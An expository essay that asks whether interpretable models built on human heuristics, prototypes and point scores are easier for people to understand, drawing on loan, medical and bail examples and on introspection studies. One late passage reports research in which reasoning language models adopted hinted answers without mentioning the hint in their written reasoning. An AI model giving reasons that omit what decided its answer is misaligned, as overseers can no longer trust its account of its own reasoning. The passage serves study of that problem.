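# Machine learning modelled on human thinking: does it make decisions easier to interpret?

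## What it means for a person to understand a model's decision

Machine learning models are programs that learn from past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. Lenders, hospitals and courts use them, but the people who act on a model's answer or are affected by it often cannot tell how the model reached it. Some researchers try to fix this by drawing on psychology and decision theory. They design models around the shortcuts people use to decide, the typical examples people compare things with, the limits of human memory, or the similarities people see, and they expect the models' decisions to be easier to understand. This expectation tends to merge the claims that a model resembles human thinking, that it is simple, and that people understand it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so whether the expectation is correct depends largely on what "understand" means.

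A woman who earns 30,000 a year applies to borrow 18,000. The lender uses a fast-and-frugal tree, which in this case consists of three questions in a fixed order. Has the applicant missed a payment in the last two years? Is the loan more than half the applicant's annual income? Has the applicant held their current job for less than a year? The lender refuses the loan at the first "yes" and grants it if all three answers are "no". The woman has missed no payments, but 18,000 is more than half of 30,000, so the lender refuses the loan at the second question. She can check this in a few seconds, and she can also work out what the lender would do with her brother's application.

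Now suppose a different lender uses a large neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through millions of adjustable weights. The network takes in three hundred facts about the applicant and puts out a 31% probability that she will fail to repay, which is above the lender's limit of 25%. Someone could in principle spend months redoing the arithmetic on paper and get 31% again, but still not understand why the probability was that high.

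*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, cites the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires US creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. The second lender would have to find such reasons, though the applicant might not be able to act on them.

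### Four things a person might be able to do

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They knew this left open what counts as understandable. They objected that researchers mostly called a class of models interpretable because it looked that way, and proposed giving people tasks to do with a model and counting how often they got them right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, developed this approach further. They argued that nobody can measure interpretability directly, and that an experimenter can only vary factors such as the number of inputs or the display and observe what users can do. On this view, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand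 how a model reaches its decisions, as shown by what the person can then do.

The most common test is simulation, in which a person is given a case and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A harder test is to reason about changes to the case. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have people say what must be different for the model to reach another decision, while other experimenters alter the case themselves and ask for the new output, which is easier to score. People can also try to notice when the model is wrong. With neural networks, they can try to describe what some part of the network responds to, a task with no real counterpart in the three-question rule. The input pattern that the part responds to is called a feature, and researchers have click tests and description tests for it.

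A person can have one of these abilities without the others, even when the rule has only three questions. Our applicant follows the rule correctly and concludes that she was refused because of the size of the loan. She applies again for 15,000. The lender refuses again because she has been in her job for only eight months, and the third question, which her first application never reached, now decides the case. She simulated the rule without a mistake but was wrong about what would change its answer. Suppose also that she has done the same job for six years, and the file shows eight months only because her employer changed its name. She could not find that error by following the rule, however skilfully, because finding it requires knowing about the employer.

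Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared how well people performed on simulation and the "what if" task in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and kept the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) and a very small neural network with three units in its middle layer. For the regression and the network, people followed worksheets to do the sums. The experimenters then changed one input slightly and asked for the model's new answer, without providing blanks for redoing the calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

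| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 | 719 of 930 | 594 of 930 |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 | 579 of 930 | 425 of 930 |
| Small neural network | 556 of 930 | 499 of 930 | 337 of 930 |

For the network, 556 is clearly better than chance and 499 is not. People had carried out its arithmetic, some of them for more than half an hour, and had little idea of how it would behave on a case close to the one they had just computed. This counts against using simulation as the only test of understanding, at least where people simulate by filling in a worksheet. The inputs were also letters with made-up numbers attached, so people could not draw on any knowledge of loans or other subjects. Results with meaningful inputs could be better or worse.

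Being able to predict a model's output also doesn't guarantee noticing its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a two-input model with its weights displayed predicted its output best. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, people who could see the weights stayed closer to its price than people who could not. This difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment where a note pointed out the odd layout, so the most likely explanation is that people who saw the weights had too much to look at. Here the display made it harder to catch the model's mistake, even though catching mistakes is the usual reason given for showing people a model's workings.

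### Feeling that one understands

It would be much easier to ask people whether they understand. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tried this in a loan setting. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote. A widely used method called SHAP then divided each prediction among the facts about the borrower. The average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Shades of red and blue showed which facts raised or lowered the risk.

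In the online part of the study, 107 people rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they believed they knew how much each fact mattered relative to the others. The average was 4.33 when they had seen only the predictions and rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations. They then answered eight questions, six on which band the model's prediction would fall into and two on which of three applicants it would rate the riskiest or the safest. They got 2.66 right on average, while 1.86 would be expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average self-rating fell to 3.64.

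So they had learned something, though much less than they thought. The study does not show that the explanations were useless, since nobody answered the eight questions without them. Online, the effort of writing out how the model worked and then answering the questions hardly lowered participants' overconfident ratings of their own understanding, but seeing their marks did.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked for a link between the rating of each explanation and how well people predicted the model's output. Trained students made predictions before and after they saw explanations, and rated each explanation on how well it showed the reasons for the model's answer. When the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from 2.6 percentage points fewer correct predictions to 5.3 points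 more. The range for film reviews was about the same. Hase and Bansal note that this does not show there is no link, and a study of 32 students could hardly show that. But using satisfaction as a stand-in for understanding would require evidence of a link, which the study did not find.

If a model is right most of the time, a person who knows the subject can predict its output by giving the right answer, without understanding the model. An experienced loan officer, for example, might predict a network's loan decisions very well without ever having seen the network explained. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

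Researchers still use simulation as a measure, now for language models that explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to measure how useful such explanations are. Some researchers replace the person with a second language model. This saves money, but the score then shows how well a program, rather than a person, can predict the model's behavior. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also states in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations".

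### Understandable as built, or explained afterwards

A person can understand the three-question rule by reading it, but the random forest in the lending study needed a separate explanation, which SHAP supplied. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information that someone extracts from the model afterwards. A model can be transparent in its parts without being transparent as a whole. Anyone can look up the weight on income in a weighted sum of three hundred facts, but nobody can hold the whole sum in mind and calculate it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reserves "simulatable" for models that a person can inspect whole and calculate, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they qualify.

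In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that designers should build interpretable models for serious decisions from the start, rather than add explanations to black boxes. In her view, adding them is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause great harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that review papers have "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

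Rudin argues convincingly that an added explanation can be false, because it is a second and usually simplified account of the model. Our applicant might read that her income was decisive when the decision depended on a combination of income, postcode and age. The three-question rule avoids this problem because the rule is itself the model. People may still use it badly, as her second application showed. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the same tests whether the explanation is the model itself or something added to it. That seems right, because "interpretable as built" describes how a model is constructed, and whether people understand it has to be tested with people.

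### Copying the mind and fitting the reader

Much of the psychology that designers borrow goes back to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which describes how people decide with limited time, information and computing power. They may use a heuristic, a decision rule that uses little information and combines it simply. Each piece of information the rule may use is called a cue; missed payments and time in the job are cues in the loan rule. People may also compare a new case with a prototype, a typical example of its class. A lender could keep a few typical good borrowers and a few typical defaulters on file and treat each applicant like the most similar borrower on file.

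In a sparse model, only a few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) differ from zero. Such a model is relevant here because it is short, but a statistician can produce one by penalising large weights, without drawing on psychology. A model can also resemble human thinking without being short. Hase and Bansal's prototype model compares each case with stored examples, as a person might, but it uses a neural network to compute how close they are.

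Designers can try to make a model resemble a mind by copying how people learn, for instance from a few examples at a time, or how people decide, for instance by using heuristics. They can also train the model to treat things as similar when people see them as similar.

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) defines interpretability itself as resemblance between a model's processing and a person's. Suppose a model processes a case in steps b₁, b₂, … up to its output. The model is "δ-interpretable" by a person for that case if the person's own processing contains steps a₁, a₂, … such that the distance between aᵢ and bᵢ is below some small number δ at every step. The degree of interpretability is the share of cases for which this holds. Where only the outputs are visible, the definition compares just those, and near-identical answers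 count as understanding. Under this output-only version, the veteran loan officer again counts as understanding the network, even though she refuses the same people for reasons of her own.

The step-by-step version is more demanding, and Pan and Zhang concede that they cannot apply it directly, because nobody can write down the steps in a person's head. Someone may recognise a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, or as a stroke and a plus sign, or at a glance. Pan and Zhang instead train a network layer by layer, with a penalty that encourages sparse features. They show a user what each unit responds to, keep the units to which the user can attach a meaning, and retrain the rest. In practice, then, the definition by resemblance relies on one of the four tasks, describing what a part responds to, and a user who could do this for every unit might still be unable to say whether the network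 would grant a loan.

Fitting a model to its reader is a different aim from modelling it on human thinking. The model has to suit what the reader can take in, but it doesn't have to work the way the reader thinks. A bus timetable, for example, is designed to be easy for passengers to read, not to represent how they think. The fit also depends on who is reading and how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast hospital staff, who must quickly grasp a decision at the bedside, with a scientist who has hours or days to study a model's output.

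Broniatowski bases his whole account on such differences. In his usage, an "interpretation" conveys what an output means for the user's purposes, and an "explanation" describes the mechanism that produced it. His example is a rejected rental application. An engineer may want the coefficients of the equation and the threshold that the applicant's score missed. The applicant needs to hear that she has no rental history and should establish one. For the woman with the loan, the equivalent would be advice to ask for no more than 15,000 and to correct her job's start date.

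## The argument that human-like models are easier to understand

The idea of building machines on human thinking goes back to the first years of artificial intelligence. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. Gigerenzer recounts in *Psychological AI* (2023) that Simon's wife, children and graduate students first carried out its subroutines by hand. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* (2022) notes that the concept of a heuristic, on which the program's success depended, came from psychology. Simon also wanted to make computers intelligent by finding the heuristics that chess masters use and writing them down as formal rules. He and his students asked masters to think aloud while they played, and in 1958 he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. It took 39 years, and the winner,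 IBM's Deep Blue, did not play like a chess master. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". However, chess experts had tuned the heuristics it used to evaluate positions.

Simon wanted to copy human thinking because he expected it to make computers clever. Later researchers kept his method and also expected it to make the computers' decisions easier for people to understand.

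### Three proposals

Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, revived Simon's programme under the name psychological AI, by which he means using findings about the mind to construct an algorithm. A resemblance to the mind that someone notices afterwards is not enough, and neither is drawing on the biology of the brain, so a neural network inspired by the visual cortex does not qualify on that basis alone.

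Gigerenzer also limits the programme in a way that Simon did not. In most of life, unlike in a lottery, people don't know every possible outcome and its consequences in advance, because the list of outcomes is incomplete or changes without warning. Decision theorists call this uncertainty. Gigerenzer expects complex algorithms with plenty of data to do best on stable, well-defined problems such as chess, and heuristics to be useful under uncertainty.

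One of Gigerenzer's examples is a parent who must choose whether a child will swim in the river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. Anyone who adds this to the record gets two accidents against twelve and sends the child swimming, whereas a sensible parent suspects that the river has changed and ignores the old record. Relying only on the latest event can be the better policy when conditions are unstable, though it can be an error when they are stable. An algorithm that does this needs very little input. Gigerenzer's flu forecast, for example, just repeats last week's figure. He considers such an algorithm transparent as well.

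In *Towards Anthropomorphic Machine Learning*, Angelov and Gu (2018) start from human abilities that they thought the neural networks of the time lacked. A person can recognise the Sydney Opera House after seeing it once. People keep learning all their lives and add new categories without stopping to retrain, using a brain that runs on about 12 watts. Angelov and Gu want machines that have the same abilities, detect when a case is unlike any they have processed before, and exchange what they have learned with other machines.

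Angelov and Gu also want these machines to explain their decisions, as they believe people always can. They write that nobody says "this is a parrot, but I do not know why". A person would mention the head, the beak and the colour of the feathers. To get similar explanations from a machine, they use prototypes, which are stored examples, and the system can show which of them a new case most resembles. Their image classifier, the Deep Rule-Based system, works this way.

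Most of the abilities on their list have little to do with whether people can understand a model. A lender's model that learned from ten loans instead of ten million could still be impossible to follow. One that never stops learning could be harder to understand, since the rule our applicant worked out on Monday might not hold on Friday. The ability to explain decisions would help her, and the ability to recognize unfamiliar cases might too. A warning that she is unlike any borrower in the data would give the loan officer a reason to look at her file more carefully.

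Condry (2016), in *Meaningful Models*, begins with how people learn concepts. A concept, on his account, is a symbol tied to a set of features, as "dog" is tied to furry, two ears, four legs and a tail. What something means also depends on its context. A small stone lying on a sheet of paper has the "form" of a stone, but its "function" is to hold the paper down, so there it means a paperweight. From this Condry draws practical advice, mostly on fitting a model to its reader. He advises designers to state what a model takes in and what its output is for, use few attributes, fit the model into a process its users already follow, and present the results in a familiar format. He relies on a rule of thumb from Stefan Rüping's 2006 doctoral thesis, that people tend to find familiar things understandable.

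### The argument they share

None of these authors sets out the whole argument, but something like this lies behind their proposals:

1. People readily grasp a process that matches the one they use themselves.
2. Psychologists have identified the process that people use.
3. A machine can use the same process without losing much accuracy.
4. People will therefore find the machine's decisions easier to understand.

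Pan and Zhang define interpretability as such a match, so the first statement is true by their definition. Without that definition, it is a claim about people and could be false.

The conclusion that human-like models are easier to understand is a claim about people as well as models, and none of the three proposals included a test of it. Gigerenzer calls his algorithms transparent because they are short and open to inspection. Angelov and Gu believe that users can easily understand what their system has learned by looking at the prototypes. Condry reports no experiment. The lack of a test is not unusual. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, the cognitive psychologist Eric Taylor complained that most papers on explanation techniques include no test of whether people understand the machine any better afterwards, which he called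 "a huge blind spot".

### Do people know how they decide?

To recognise their own way of deciding in a machine, people presumably have to know how they decide. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that they often don't. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

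In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them still remembered the pairs, but they explained their choice by saying that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often consult a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than a memory of making it.

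This is a problem for the claim that people understand a process like their own. A stocking recommender that copied the shoppers exactly would favour whatever lay on the right, and the shoppers would find it baffling. If it chose by fabric instead, they would probably find it sensible, even though they had not chosen that way themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a student who said she liked the box could have been right too.

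Other critics think the studies tested the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerned the causes of people's decision process, whereas introspection should be judged by what people can report about the process itself. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, made the related point that people can report what they are attending to, particularly if they think aloud during the task. They go wrong when asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. A shopper who paid no attention to the order of the stockings had nothing to remember about it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they feel, though *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (2021) says that sceptics about introspection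 often forget this.

The best evidence in favour of introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting computational models to the choices. The correlation between a participant's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. In a third, where people chose between films, it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had an easier task, because they had gone by a single attribute and only needed to name it. But leaving out everyone who had used a single attribute lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

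Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned money for working out how the participant had decided. The observers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants probably knew something that nobody could infer from the choices alone.

People knew less about how they made their decisions than about how much weight they gave each attribute. Their reports of whether they had used a particular shortcut, such as considering only one attribute, were weakly related to the fitted models, with standardised coefficients between 0.22 and 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. This is a problem for psychological AI because it copies these shortcuts.

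A home described by nine attributes is quite similar to a loan file. For decisions of that kind, people seem to know fairly well which facts they rely on, and could perhaps recognise the same priorities in a model. This self-knowledge doesn't extend to influences they never noticed, such as the order of the stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory also offers a way to save the argument. If people share beliefs about what counts as a good reason, they should easily follow a model that uses those reasons. Missed payments are an obvious reason to refuse a loan, so readers don't need to be told why a model uses them. Such a model would match readers' beliefs about how decisions are made, which may differ from how they actually make them. This version of the claim is more plausible than the original and close to Condry's rule of thumb. Designers would also need different research, on what people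 accept as a reason rather than on how they choose.

### Which process should a machine copy?

Angelov and Gu's parrot is an example of recognition, which people are much worse at introspecting about. Nisbett and Wilson took it as generally agreed that people have almost no awareness of how they perceive and remember. Someone asked "What is your mother's maiden name?" answers at once, and usually has no idea how the name came to mind. Practice also makes the steps harder to report because, as Ericsson and Simon note, repeated processes tend to become automatic and leave few intermediate steps to describe. An experienced birdwatcher may see a parrot first and think about its beak afterwards. Describing a face can even make people worse at picking it out of a group later, which is hard to explain if they recognise faces through such descriptions.

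So the claim that people can always say why they recognise something seems wrong, at least if "why" refers to the process of recognition. Angelov and Gu don't much need the claim, because a reader can compare the beak and feathers in a photograph with those of the system's typical parrot, whether or not people use those features to recognise parrots. But then the explanation works because the reader can check it, not because it resembles human thinking.

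They might instead question how much of the mind's work is unconscious, since some well-known findings about it have been hard to replicate. *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition* (2017) describes twelve attempts to replicate findings on the unconscious learning of hidden patterns, one of which succeeded. *Definitely maybe* (2015) discusses similar problems with the idea that people make complex decisions better when they are not thinking about them. But these failures concern learning and deliberate choice, and they don't show that people have access to how they see a parrot. If anything, they count against Condry, whose account of concepts starts from unconscious learning.

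Even when people can report how they decide, they don't all decide in the same way. Pan and Zhang conceded that people differ in how they read a handwritten 4, and Morris and colleagues measured how people differ in making choices. Only 40% of their participants fitted the "classically rational" model, which weighs every attribute and adds up the results. Some combination of three shortcuts fitted the others better. A lender who copied any one of these methods would match how some applicants decide, but not others.

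Gigerenzer replies that people have a toolbox of heuristics, each of which works well in some environments and badly in others, and that a designer should choose the one that suits the problem. This is reasonable advice if the aim is to predict well, but the designer may then choose a heuristic that the reader has never used.

In *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, Katsikopoulos (2024) describes a case in which the better rule was less like the human one. Between 2004 and 2009, soldiers at NATO checkpoints in Afghanistan had to judge whether approaching cars were hostile. In 1,020 of 1,053 recorded incidents with civilians, they seem to have relied on a single cue, whether the car appeared to follow instructions, for instance by slowing down. The incidents left 204 people injured or killed. Katsikopoulos and a colleague consulted military experts and combined that cue with others in a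 fast-and-frugal tree. They estimated that the tree would have reduced the casualties to 78. The tree is human-like only in the looser sense that a person could carry it out at a checkpoint, which is very close to saying that it is simple.

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer look far more like a person thinking aloud than a decision tree does, and nobody needs training to read them, but the written reasoning may not show what decided the answer. Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because people then voice what they are already attending to, and we can't assume the same of a model's text. In experiments that began in 2023 and continued in 2025 with newer reasoning models, researchers added hints to questions and found that models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The students who named Tide did much the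 same, so one way a model can resemble people is by giving plausible reasons that omit what decided the answer. The omission is probably less of a danger on problems too long for the model to solve without writing down the steps. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton, warned in the Association for Psychological Science article that explicit reasoning can lead both people and models to a new conclusion that is wrong. She and her colleagues found three tasks, including recognising a face, on which models did worse when they reasoned step by step.

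### What human-like models cost in accuracy

Gigerenzer calls it a myth that more accurate models are harder to interpret, though many researchers take this for granted. He points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, published by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2016, has no numbers on its axes and appears not to be based on any data. He also cites a review of 97 studies that compared simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity increased the error by 27% on average.

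An average across forecasting problems is little evidence about chess or image recognition, and Gigerenzer doesn't claim otherwise. He expects psychological AI to reach its limits at well-defined tasks with stable rules. Lending is probably the kind of problem he thinks it suits, since it involves predicting what people will do over several years in an economy that may change. The distinction is not sharp, though. He mentions that researchers have used a finding about human heuristics to speed up learning in Tetris, whose rules never change. Angelov and Gu don't make this distinction. They expect human-level precision and demonstrate their approach on images, where deep networks are strongest.

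Within the limits Gigerenzer sets, the claim about accuracy is the best supported part of the argument. But much of the evidence for it compares simple methods with complex ones, and simple methods are not necessarily based on psychology.

### Simplicity without psychology

Rudin's case for building interpretable models from the start does not depend on copying people. As Katsikopoulos notes, she and the operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas suggest deriving sparse models as solutions to optimisation problems. In a simple version of this, a computer searches for the rule with the lowest value of

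error on past cases + λ × number of questions

where λ is the amount of accuracy that the designer would give up to save one question. Suppose λ is half a percentage point. A three-question loan rule that is wrong about 12% of past loans scores 12 + 1.5 = 13.5. A nine-question rule that is wrong about 11% scores 11 + 4.5 = 15.5, so the computer prefers the shorter rule. It needs no information about how people think.

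The search might well return the three questions from the first lender's tree. A psychologist might also arrive at them by watching loan officers at work. The applicant would understand the rule equally well in either case, so a model's origin can matter to her only if it leads to a different model. In practice, researchers also mix the two methods. In the bail rule that Gigerenzer presents as psychological AI, a statistical procedure selects the features, and the idea of rounding their weights comes from psychology. He also counts computer-optimised rule lists among the models that people can understand.

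Psychologists can still reply that the formula penalizes each question only because someone chose to measure a rule's difficulty by its number of questions. It could instead penalize decimals, exceptions or the need to keep a running total. Psychology can help determine which of these people find difficult, though this is again about fitting the model to its reader. Studying how people decide can also help when data are scarce. The checkpoint records contained only seven suicide attacks, and the soldiers had not identified the attackers in any of them, so standard statistical techniques were of no use and the researchers turned to experts.

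To test whether human-likeness itself makes a model easier to understand, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping simplicity fixed. The differences between people that Morris and colleagues found make this possible. Each participant would first decide a hundred loan applications, and the researchers would fit a model to those decisions. Each participant would then study two models, one fitted to their own decisions and one to a stranger's, without knowing where either came from. Every model would go to its owner and to one stranger, so length and accuracy would be the same in both conditions. If people understood their own models better, the likely reason would be that those models matched how they decide. Because some participants rely on one fact and others on nine, the researchers could also measure the effect of length.

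Like the experienced loan officer, participants could predict their own model's output just by deciding the case themselves. To prevent this, the researchers could alter one weight in every model before showing it, then ask about cases in which the alteration changes the decision. Participants who relied only on their own judgment would get these cases wrong.

If people did equally well with both models, simplicity would be enough, and designers could let the optimiser decide everything else. Any advantage for their own models would matter most among long models, because human-likeness would then help where simplicity isn't possible. People might be worse at spotting mistakes in their own models, however, because someone who never considers how long an applicant has held a job is unlikely to notice when a model wrongly ignores it too.

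## Decision shortcuts turned into prediction rules

Many heuristics are already close to being algorithms. Once someone specifies which cues to look at, when to stop looking and how to decide, a computer can follow the heuristic as well as a person can. Researchers have compared the predictions of three such heuristics, take-the-best, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees, with those of much larger models.

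### Three simple procedures

Take-the-best chooses between two options. Suppose the lender can make only one more loan and must choose between our applicant and her brother. The lender first ranks its cues by validity, which is how often a cue identifies the right person when it differs between the two borrowers. Say the records contain 100 pairs in which one borrower repaid, the other defaulted, and exactly one of them had a clean payment record. If the borrower with the clean record repaid in 80 of those pairs, the cue's validity is 80%.

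The lender then goes down the list until it reaches a cue on which the two applicants differ, and decides by that cue. Both have clean payment records, so the lender moves on. The brother wants to borrow less than half his income and his sister wants more than half of hers, so he gets the loan. Cues further down the list make no difference, even if all of them favour her.

Tallying uses every cue and gives each the same weight. Suppose there are five: a clean payment record, a loan of no more than half the applicant's income, at least a year in the job, some savings, and an existing account with the lender. The sister has three of these, the clean record, the savings and the account. Her brother has two, the clean record and the modest loan, so tallying gives the loan to her.

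Tallying can also classify single cases if it has a cut-off. Katsikopoulos describes a rule that the historian Allan Lichtman devised for US presidential elections. It consists of 13 true-or-false statements, nearly all of them about the party that holds the White House, such as "Economy not in recession during campaign". If six or more are false, the challenger is predicted to win. Lichtman counted three false statements in 2012 and predicted that Obama would win again, and in 2016 he counted six and predicted that Trump would win. He had a long run of correct predictions, but in 2024 he used the rule and wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win. The count is easy to follow, but some of the inputs are less clear because they are matters of judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic. In 2016, changing one of the six false statements to true would have reversed the prediction.

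A fast-and-frugal tree classifies one case at a time, as the three-question loan rule does. Every question has two answers, and at least one of them leads straight to a decision. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example with three questions. If a scan of blood flow to the heart shows a defect, the patient is at high risk of heart disease. If the scan is normal and the patient has any of three kinds of chest pain, the risk is low. The remaining patients are at high risk if an X-ray test shows at least one major blood vessel, and at low risk otherwise.

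Phillips and colleagues apply this tree to a 65-year-old woman with a normal scan and one of the three kinds of chest pain. It classifies her as low risk after two questions, with no calculation. They then work through a logistic regression for the same woman, which is harder to use and needs four facts about her. It gives a 70.7% probability of heart disease, which puts her in the high-risk group. It does so because her X-ray test showed one vessel. If the test had shown none, the probability would have been about 41%, below the 50% threshold. The tree doesn't use the X-ray test for this patient, so she could follow its reasoning perfectly and not learn that one of her results suggested a higher risk.

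### How a computer learns a tree

FFTrees is also a free software package that builds such trees from data. Suppose our lender gives it 120 past loans, of which 20 ended in default and 100 were repaid. The lender wants to refuse defaulters and accept everyone else. A tree's sensitivity is the share of defaulters it refuses, and its specificity is the share of good borrowers it accepts. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy.

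The program first chooses a threshold for each cue. It tries 20 values by default, but suppose it tries only three for the size of the loan: 30%, 50% and 70% of annual income. Refusing everyone above 30% would stop 15 of the 20 defaulters but also turn away 48 of the 100 good borrowers, for a balanced accuracy of 63.5%. A 50% threshold would stop 12 defaulters and turn away 23 good borrowers (68.5%), and a 70% threshold would stop 6 and turn away 8 (61%). The program therefore picks 50%, which has the highest balanced accuracy.

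The program then ranks the cues by how well each predicts alone. A missed payment has a balanced accuracy of 75%, the size of the loan 68.5%, and less than a year in the job 63%, so the questions go in that order. It keeps at most four cues unless the user changes the limit.

Next, the program chooses which answer to each question leads to an immediate decision. After the question about missed payments, the lender could either refuse everyone who answers "yes" or accept everyone who answers "no", and then go on with the others. The question about the size of the loan offers the same choice. The last question offers no choice, because both answers must end in a decision. Three questions therefore allow 2 × 2 = 4 patterns, and n questions allow 2^(n−1). The program builds a tree for every pattern and counts the results.

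| The lender refuses applicants with | Defaulters refused, of 20 | Good borrowers accepted, of 100 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a missed payment, a large loan or a new job | 19 | 50 | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| a missed payment, or both a large loan and a new job | 15 | 85 | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| a missed payment and also a large loan or a new job | 10 | 94 | 72.0% | 58.8% |
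| a missed payment, a large loan and a new job | 3 | 99 | 57.0% | 31.8% |

Finally, the program picks the tree with the highest score, calculated as

w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much worse it is to miss a defaulter than to turn away a good borrower. The lender has to supply w, since the data can't show how much the lender minds each mistake. With w at 0.8, the winner is the tree our applicant faced, which refuses anyone with a single "yes". With w at 0.5, the lender would refuse people with a missed payment, or with both a large loan and a new job. Her second application, for 15,000, would then have succeeded, because she had missed no payments and the loan was not more than half her income. Nothing in the three questions would tell her that the refusal depended on how the lender weighed the two kinds of mistake.

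The program also removes later questions that settle fewer than 10% of the cases. It evaluates each cue separately, so it could miss a cue that matters only in combination with another. A variant recalculates the thresholds and ranking after each question for the cases still undecided, but it was no more accurate in Phillips and colleagues' tests.

The newer methods take the shape of their trees from psychology but use a computer search to fill in the content. Older methods are closer to a mental shortcut, since a person can carry them out on paper by splitting every numerical cue at its median and working out the exits from simple proportions. In Phillips and colleagues' comparison, trees from two older methods had average balanced accuracies of 0.64 and 0.75, compared with 0.81 for the newer methods. The older methods had no limit on the number of questions, which may explain part of the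 gap.

### Turning a regression into points

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, start from a regression and simplify it. They call their method "select, regress and round". A standard statistical procedure selects a few useful features, adding one at a time. A logistic regression on those features then gives each a weight, β. The last step turns the weights into whole numbers between −M and M with the formula

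points for feature j = round(M × βⱼ / largest |β|)

If M is 3 and the regression gives weights of 1.2, 0.75 and 0.3, the points are 3, 2 and 1. A person applies the rule by adding up the points and comparing the total with a cut-off.

They tried it on bail decisions. After an arrest in the US, a judge may release the defendant until the trial or set bail, and people who can't pay often wait in jail. In the jurisdiction studied, the only legally relevant consideration was whether the defendant would come back to court. The data covered 165,000 cases of non-violent offences.

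The first version of the rule used five features and gave people in unstable housing three points, the maximum. That score may be statistically correct, but it would count against the poor. After discussions with the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only age and previous failures to appear in court.

| Age | Points | Previous failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
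| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

With a cut-off of 3.5, a 24-year-old who has missed court once scores 2 + 2 = 4, and the judge would set bail. A 35-year-old with the same record scores 1 + 2 = 3 and would be released. About 20% of the released defendants who scored 3 failed to appear. The short list of points also made the housing problem easy to spot, which is an advantage of rules like this one, because someone would have had to search for the problem among hundreds of unrounded weights.

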